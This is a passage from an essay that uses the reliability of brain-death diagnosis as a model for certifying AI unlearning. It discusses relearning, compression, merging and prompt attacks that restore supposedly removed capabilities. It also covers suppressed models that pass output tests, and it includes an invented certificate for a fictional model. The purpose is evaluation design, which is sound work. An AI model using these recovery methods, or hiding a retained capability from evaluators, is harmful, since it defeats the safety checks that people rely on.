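Shewmon and Salamon conclude that the original diagnosis was wrong, even though it followed the guidelines and was supported by four EEGs and a blood-flow scan. According to *When does life end?*, Shewmon's explanation is that her brain received too little blood for the scan to detect but enough to allow some healing. Joffe and colleagues warn that nobody knows how many other patients diagnosed as brain-dead are in this state.

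In HCPLive's *How Jahi McMath's Case Exposed the Limits of Brain Death* (2026), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan defends the diagnosis by arguing that isolated hormonal activity does not amount to organized brain function. This answers the argument from puberty well, since hormone control often persists after a correct diagnosis, but it does not explain the responses to commands.

In *Response to Machado et al. re Jahi McMath*, Lewis (2018) answers researchers who had cited changes in McMath's heart rate as evidence of brain activity. Lewis notes that the accepted guidelines do not mention heart rate variability. But a test can be informative without being in the guidelines, and the question is whether the guidelines were wrong about McMath.

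In *Jahi McMath, a New Disorder of Consciousness*, Machado (2021) takes a position between the two sides. Minimally conscious patients keep at least some brainstem reflexes and usually breathe without help, but McMath had all the clinical findings of brain death. Machado therefore proposes that she had a previously undescribed disorder, and says this does not contradict the concept of brain death.

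Repeating the bedside examination could not have settled the dispute, because it would not have detected occasional responses to commands. The videos are not conclusive, and *When does life end?* holds that nobody has proved beyond doubt that consciousness returned. The claim made in the English court is therefore still defensible if it covers only completed examinations and proven recoveries, but the claim that no neurologic function ever returns is much weaker.

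### The self-fulfilling record

Doctors usually end treatment or remove organs soon after declaring brain death, so few patients live long enough for anyone to see a recovery. Joffe and colleagues therefore call it circular to cite the lack of recoveries as proof that the diagnosis is reliable. Shewmon notes that if the two-year-old's parents had agreed to donate his organs, nobody would have learned of the mistake.

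How people discovered the other cases supports this. Of the seven patients that Joffe and colleagues list, two began breathing in the operating room and two others began breathing after staff had disconnected the ventilator. Dunlap's cousin happened to test him during preparations for surgery. All these discoveries came in a short interval between the declaration and what would normally have followed it.

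Some patients do stay on support much longer. Joffe and colleagues cite a 1998 collection by Shewmon in which 161 patients survived at least a week after the diagnosis, 32 for four weeks and seven for more than six months. One boy remained on support for 20 years, and an autopsy found no identifiable brain tissue. His case is strong evidence that at least some diagnoses are correct. The collection as a whole is weaker evidence because it lists patients who stayed brain-dead and leaves out anyone who recovered.

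The test for brain death also varies between countries and hospitals. *Quality improvement in the determination of death by neurologic criteria* cites a survey in which only 78% of national policies set a minimum temperature for testing, ranging from 32 to 36°C. Only 10% of the policies covered cooled patients, and only two specified how long to wait after rewarming. Wijdicks and colleagues mention similar differences among leading US hospitals, including in the number of examinations. A record without errors in a country that requires 36°C and a long wait is therefore weak evidence that testing is reliable in a country that allows it at 32°C.

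### The rule of three

Even a perfect record leaves room for error. Suppose a proportion $p$ of declarations are wrong and every mistake eventually comes to light. The chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If doctors fully follow 300 independent cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

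Small studies prove much less. Wijdicks and colleagues describe one in which a magnetic resonance scan correctly found blood flow in all ten comatose patients who were not brain-dead. They calculated that the scan could still be wrong in up to 27.8% of such patients. The formula above gives 26% because it uses a slightly different method of calculation.

Nguyen and Zainer cite a much larger pooled result, in which scans with radioactive tracers did not wrongly indicate death in any of 458 patients who were not brain-dead. By the rule of three, the true error rate in such patients could still be as high as about one in 150. Even that bound is doubtful, because 99% of the studies in the review had a high risk of bias. An older series that Nguyen and Zainer also cite found no detectable blood flow in five of ten patients who were not brain-dead, so the absence of errors in the pooled result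 may depend partly on which studies the reviewers included.

To show that fewer than one declaration in 10,000 is wrong, doctors would need to fully follow about 30,000 cases and find no errors. The UK has about 1,500 cases a year, so this would take 20 years even if every patient stayed on support. Shewmon concludes that an adequate study would be impossibly large.

Stopping treatment weakens the bound because it hides mistakes. If only a share $d$ of the errors would come to light, then

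$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{nd}.$$

If no errors are found in 300 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% when every error would be discovered, but 10% when each error has only a 10% chance of being discovered. If that chance is 1%, the bound reaches 100%, so the clean record places no limit on the error rate.

An American study from the early 1970s shows how large the effect can be. Joffe and colleagues report that 185 patients met its criteria for brain death, and none survived. But doctors withdrew support from 114 of them at 24 hours. The hearts of another 53 stopped within 2.9 days, and those of the remaining 18 stopped within a week. The upper bound on the share of patients who might have survived depends on which of them had a fair chance to show it:

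| Patients counted | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone who met the criteria | 185 | 1.6% |
| Those still on support after 24 hours | 71 | 4.1% |
| Those whose hearts beat for more than 2.9 days | 18 | 15% |

Even the last row is generous, since a week is a short time to recover from a severe brain injury. About 2% of the patients also made some effort to breathe after doctors withdrew support. However, the study used looser criteria than today's and tested for apnea by watching whether patients tried to breathe while still on the ventilator.

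The bound also depends on what counts as an error. Defenders of the criteria often exclude a recovery because the doctors had missed a confounder or skipped a test. That makes sense for judging whether the written criteria work when doctors follow them perfectly. But a patient's family needs to know how often declarations are wrong in practice, including through doctors' mistakes. Counting one error in 300 cases instead of none raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

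### Why failed attacks on a model prove less

If an evaluator tries 300 ways of restoring a forgotten capability and all of them fail, the rule of three does not support the conclusion that fewer than 1% of such methods work, because the evaluator chose the methods instead of drawing them at random from all possible ones. Evaluators will tend to choose methods that are well known and affordable.

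Even a valid bound of 1% would give little reassurance. Suppose one method in 200 recovers the capability. An evaluator who tries 300 methods at random has a 22% chance of finding none that work, while someone who later tries 1,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one, which is all they need. An attacker can also learn from each failure, and a small change to a failed method may make it work. In the relearning experiments described earlier, doubling the learning rate raised recovery from almost none to a large amount. Likewise, the deliberately suppressed model passed every output-based test in 12 of 45 cells (combinations of model and random seed), so someone who could choose the cell could make it pass every time.

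People who want to restore a capability can read the evaluator's report and try another method. Patients' injuries do not adapt to the examination, so if hospitals follow the same rules, next year's patients will probably resemble this year's. A record with proper follow-up would therefore help to predict the error rate.

Evaluators can still use the rule of three for narrower questions about models. If they draw 300 facts at random from a large forget set and a particular relearning method restores none of them, that method probably restores fewer than 1% of the facts in the set. This holds only if the facts come back independently. If one mechanism suppresses them all, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than a single result would.

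Certified models have a major advantage over patients declared brain-dead, whom doctors cannot re-examine once surgeons have removed their organs. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model and try new methods on it years later. When researchers showed in 2024 that rounding a model's weights could bring back forgotten material, anyone with a saved copy of an older unlearned model could check it for the same weakness.

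This advantage is wasted if testing stops once a model is certified. A lack of reported recoveries would then be as uninformative as it is for patients whose doctors have turned off the ventilator. A useful record would include the number of certified models in which people had seriously tried to restore the lost capability, and how many of those attempts had succeeded. If a later test restores the capability, the developer can withdraw the certificate and lower the estimated success rate of the unlearning method used.

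## Who certifies, and what the certificate should say

A certificate needs to identify the exact model and record what the evaluators did, or the developer can't withdraw the right one if a later test restores the lost capability. Hospitals already have similar paperwork for brain death and rules about who may complete it.

### Qualified and separate examiners

In the UK, at least two doctors make the diagnosis. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges requires each to have held full registration for more than five years and to be competent in this kind of testing. At least one must be a consultant (a senior hospital doctor). The US recommendations that Guideline Central reproduces set no minimum number of years, but doctors need credentials from the hospital and should demonstrate their competence, for example by completing a supervised evaluation.

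An inexperienced doctor might mistake a spinal reflex for brain activity, or a ventilator breath triggered by the heartbeat for the patient's own. Model evaluators have no license comparable to a doctor's, but a practical exam would be easy to set. An examiner could toss a coin 20 times to choose between a model that was never taught a capability and one in which it was suppressed, then ask a team to identify which model was chosen each time. A team that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

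Doctors who diagnose brain death in the UK must not be acting for the organ retrieval and transplant service at the time, and they can't help decide who receives the patient's organs. The US recommendations also exclude anyone involved in surgically recovering organs. These rules keep people who need a declaration of death from making it. But the UK's FICM form lets a hospital's clinical lead for organ donation be one of the two doctors, since that person is likely to have a lot of relevant experience.

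The separation rule transfers well to models. A developer who wants to release a model benefits from a pass, and so does a company that sold the unlearning method. An outside evaluator may also favor a pass in the hope of another contract. Fixing the fee in advance and letting the evaluator publish any verdict would help. Evaluators who have built a reputation by breaking models have an incentive to report a failure, which is another reason to require control models whatever the result.

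Outsiders already test some AI models. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests by METR, an evaluation organization, as well as Anthropic's own. To certify unlearning, outsiders would need not only to send prompts but also to have the weights for relearning tests, the model from before unlearning to check their code, and the training records to confirm how the developer removed the capability. This access is risky because, as Xu and colleagues warn, comparing copies from before and after unlearning can reveal what the developer removed. Evaluators may therefore have to work on the developer's secure computers.

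### One examination or two

In the UK, two doctors carry out two full sets of tests, each with an apnea test. Usually one doctor performs the first set while the other watches, and they swap for the second. The second set can follow soon after the first, once the patient's blood gases are back to their earlier levels. In the US, one examination and one apnea test are enough for an adult. A second clinician "may" do a separate examination, where "may" marks the weakest grade of recommendation.

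Repeating the tests can catch a slip, such as touching the white of the eye instead of the cornea. It does little to rule out a sedative, which will still be in the blood an hour later. The US rule avoids a second apnea test in an unstable patient. It is hard to know which rule prevents more mistakes.

Tests are easier to repeat on models than on patients because evaluators can work on copies, but a second team should write its own scorer and choose its own relearning data instead of only watching the first team. This is closer to the separate examination that US doctors may add than to the UK's paired examination.

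A certificate should also list all earlier attempts, including any that the developer abandoned, so that every result counts. Suppose a test wrongly passes 30% of models in which a capability is suppressed, and that repeated tests make independent errors. If a model has to pass twice, 9% of the suppressed models will be certified. If the developer can instead commission two evaluations and publish the better one, 51% will be, and with five evaluations, 83%.

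### Setting the limits first

The FICM form makes it difficult to adjust a limit after seeing the result. Before the final blood sample of the apnea test, doctors calculate the target carbon dioxide pressure and write it down. The permitted ranges for sodium and the other blood tests are printed beside the blanks. Each doctor answers most of the other questions separately, and answers them again for the second set of tests. If the doctors can't exclude a confounder, they have to record how they dealt with it.

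Evaluators can do the same by running the relearning test on the never-taught references, setting the limit from those results, and only then testing the unlearned model. Xu and colleagues recommend declaring thresholds and testing budgets in advance. Under their rules, a missing test leaves a claim unsupported, and an evaluator can't turn a failure into a pass by omitting the failed component.

They also point out that the share of tests passed depends on how the evaluator divides them. If a model passes one of two tests, its score is 50%. Splitting the test it passed into ten parts raises the score to 10 out of 11, or 91%, though the model hasn't changed.

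Evaluators should be able to change a limit that turns out to be wrong, for instance because a reference model that was never taught the material also fails it. If they change it, they must publish both the old and new limits and repeat the test on questions that nobody has used yet.

The UK rule that lasting doubt about recovery rules out the diagnosis also has an equivalent for models, a verdict of "undetermined". The evaluation plan should define it along with two others:

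- "Not removed" means that a valid test found an advantage over the never-taught references larger than the limit allows.
- "No retained advantage found within the stated budget" means that the evaluators completed every planned test, the controls behaved as expected, and no result exceeded its limit.
- "Undetermined" covers everything else, including an unfinished test, a control that failed, or references that disagree too much with one another.

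If evaluators reach a verdict of "undetermined", the developer should treat the model as if it still had the capability. Evaluators could use this verdict to avoid an awkward decision, so they should have to state what further test would settle the matter.

None of the verdicts is simply "removed", because a finite set of tests can't prove that. Xu and colleagues reserve the word "certificate" for a mathematical proof whose assumptions cover the model in question. By their definition, the document described here would be a test report.

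### What developers and regulators accept

As of late 2026, no developer, evaluator or regulator seems to have publicly accepted unlearning alone as evidence that a model was safe. There might be a case in regulatory texts, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a data-protection ruling. But industry and researchers are mostly skeptical in the statements available.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classed unlearning as exploratory in a 2025 report on safeguards. It noted that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore the capability, and that developers relied more on measures they apply after deployment, which they can assess more reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unlearning as a way to reduce specific harmful capabilities, but adds that making open-weight models robustly resist harmful fine-tuning has so far been difficult.

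Twelve developers have published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. A developer could in principle use unlearning to bring a model below such a threshold, but would then have to show that the reduction was real. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, and clear rules about who decides.

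Anthropic's approach to cybersecurity skills is probably the closest practice to certified unlearning, though it tries to limit the skills during training instead of removing them afterwards. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" these skills in Claude Opus 4.7, but still added safeguards that block risky requests.

Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity-focused training out of Claude Opus 5. According to Quartz (2026), the model still found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for such work at the time. It was much worse at turning them into working attacks, succeeding in 4 challenges where Mythos 5 succeeded in 13. Anthropic thinks the skill probably came from general improvements in the model. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic blocks requests to generate such attacks,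 so it did not treat the missing training as enough protection. This seems right, since leaving out the training had almost no effect on the model's ability to find vulnerabilities.

### A certificate for an invented model

The table shows what a one-page certificate might contain, and all its figures are invented. The model, Heron-1B, has a billion parameters. Its developer wants to remove its ability to find memory errors, which are bugs that make a program read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory. The fingerprint is a code that anyone can calculate from the file of weights, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it.

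| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | Heron-1B, release 3, 16-bit. Fingerprint begins 7c41 and ends e90b; full code attached |
| Capability | Finding memory errors in short, unfamiliar programs written in C. Other languages and models with search tools are outside the claim |
| Planned use | Closed: users exchange text with the model and can't fine-tune it |
| Method of removal | Gradient difference, then distillation into a student with random starting weights. Training logs confirm the random start |
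| Evaluators | Teams A and B, independent of the developer and each other, with fixed fees. No earlier attempts |
| Limits | Set on March 2, a week before either team received Heron |
| Confounders excluded | Faulty code, general damage, answer format, refusal, wording, and compression (8-bit, 4-bit, 30% pruned) |
| Controls | Three never-taught references; one copy of the original model with the capability suppressed |
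| Strongest relearning budget | Up to 20 million tokens per run; five learning rates, two kinds of data and three seeds, so 30 runs per model for each team |
| Other attempts | 200 automatically refined prompts per question; no gain over the references |
| Tokens needed to reach 60% accuracy | References: 9.0, 9.6 and 10.4 million. Suppressed copy: 0.6 million. Heron: 9.2 million (Team A), 8.9 million (Team B) |
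| Lowest relearning ratio | 0.93, against the middle reference. Minimum allowed: 0.80 |
| Disagreements between tests | Linear probe: no difference from the references. Flexible probe: 71% accurate on Heron, 62–64% on the references. Maximum allowed: 67% |
| Verdict | **Undetermined** |
| What would settle it | A wider relearning search, with 150 runs per model for each team |

Heron would have passed on the relearning results alone. The suppressed copy recovered after 0.6 million tokens, so the test could detect that kind of suppression, and Heron needed about as much training as the references. But the flexible probe found more information about memory errors in Heron's activations than in the references'. This might be a harmless trace of distillation, or it might give Heron a head start in relearning that 30 runs were too few to detect.

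More tokens per run would not help, because the references learn the skill from scratch after about 10 million tokens. The teams need to try more varied training instead, and to search as widely with the references. If they find a shortcut that works only for Heron, the verdict becomes "not removed". If they don't, it should become "no retained advantage found within the stated budget". Removal is defined by the capability and the speed of relearning, so a trace that helps with neither doesn't count. The probe result should stay on the certificate, since someone may later find a way to use the trace.

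The public page gives the size of the search but not the detailed settings. Other evaluators need those settings to repeat the work, but an attacker could use them to see what is left to try. Sharing them only with vetted evaluators is a reasonable compromise.

### When the model changes

The fingerprint ties the certificate to one set of weights. Further training or compression can bring a capability back, so the model should be tested again after either. *Forgetting That Sticks* warns that unlearning can fail after 4-bit compression, and that policymakers who rely on it for safety certification need to know this.

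Merging, which combines the weights of two models, can also undo unlearning. Suppose $\theta_0$ is the original model, unlearning changes its weights by $\delta_u$, and somebody else fine-tunes the original for another purpose, changing them by $\delta_v$. Averaging the two models gives

$$\frac{(\theta_0+\delta_u)+(\theta_0+\delta_v)}{2}=\theta_0+\frac{\delta_u}{2}+\frac{\delta_v}{2}.$$

Averaging the weights of an unlearned model with those of a model that was not unlearned keeps only half of the unlearning change. If unlearning had moved a weight from 30 to 33 and the other model had kept it at 30, the merged model would have 31.5. Half the change may not be enough to keep the capability suppressed, so the merged model needs its own test. Xu and colleagues recommend retesting after fine-tuning and again after merging.

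Each release also needs its own certificate. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests with safeguards off, but about the same with them on. Anyone who tested only the protected versions would have missed the increase. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that one developer ran its final safety tests on the version it released, which should be a minimum requirement.

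A certificate may also become outdated even if the model hasn't changed, because researchers find a better attack. The UK code calls for a system to review unusual brain-death cases and share the lessons with other doctors. A shared register of overturned certificates could do the same for models. If a new attack defeated one model, everyone who had used the same unlearning method would know to retest.

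### Closed and open weights

Heron's certificate covers a service in which users can only exchange text with the model, but evaluators still have to try determined prompting. Microsoft and University of Massachusetts researchers used prompting to recover supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). The figure appears to come from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which tested six unlearning methods on a small Llama model trained on TOFU's fictional authors. The prompts were written and refined by a second model that had not been trained on those authors, so it couldn't easily supply the answers itself. For a certificate, evaluators would also have to run the attack on a reference model that was never taught the facts, to see how many answers come from guessing.

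If the developer publishes the weights, users can also fine-tune, compress and merge the model as often as they like. The relearning budget then has to reflect a capable attacker's resources. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the unlearning method. Existing scores therefore can't certify a model against such attackers.

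A certificate for open weights doesn't automatically cover a closed service. If the service lets the model search the web, the model might find the missing knowledge there. The intended use therefore belongs on the certificate from the start. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta similarly states the planned deployment, such as a closed or open release, at the beginning of its risk assessment.

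### The cost of testing and the cost of a mistake

The relearning tests on Heron take far less compute than training the references. Each team tests five models: Heron, the three references and the suppressed copy. With 30 runs per model and up to 20 million tokens per run, each team uses at most 3 billion tokens, or 6 billion for both. If Heron's original model was trained on 60 billion tokens, training three references from scratch takes 180 billion, 30 times as much as all the relearning. The developer of a leading model would have to replace these references with a substitute that takes less compute, and name it on the certificate.

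Delay also has a downside. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its newest model, Astra 6.1, because internal tests showed it did not meet safety standards. That case didn't involve unlearning, but a developer whose model gets an undetermined verdict could also lose a release.

To compare the two costs, let $C$ be the cost of withholding a model that has truly lost the capability, and $H$ the harm from releasing one in which it is only suppressed. If the probability of suppression is $p$, releasing the model makes sense only if

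$$pH<(1-p)C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p<\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

In the earlier example of a method that removes the capability from 90% of models, a model that passed still had a 3.4% chance of suppression. That is acceptable if the harm is 20 times the loss from withholding, because the limit is then 4.8%. If the harm is 200 times the loss, the limit falls to 0.5%, and 3.4% is far too high. A developer can limit the harm from a closed model by withdrawing it, so the same evidence may justify a closed release but not an open one.

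The same figures show when a second evaluation is worth paying for. If its errors are independent, it catches 70% of the suppressed models that passed the first time, which reduces the expected harm by $0.034\times0.7\,H$, or about $0.024H$. It also wrongly fails 5% of the sound models, at an expected cost of about $0.048C$. If the evaluation itself costs $K$, it pays for itself when

$$H>2C+42K,$$

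in round numbers. With $C$ at \$10 million and $K$ at \$1 million, the harm would have to exceed \$62 million. An attack using a capability that the developer thought had gone could easily cause more damage than that. For a model that has merely forgotten some fictional authors, one evaluation is plenty.
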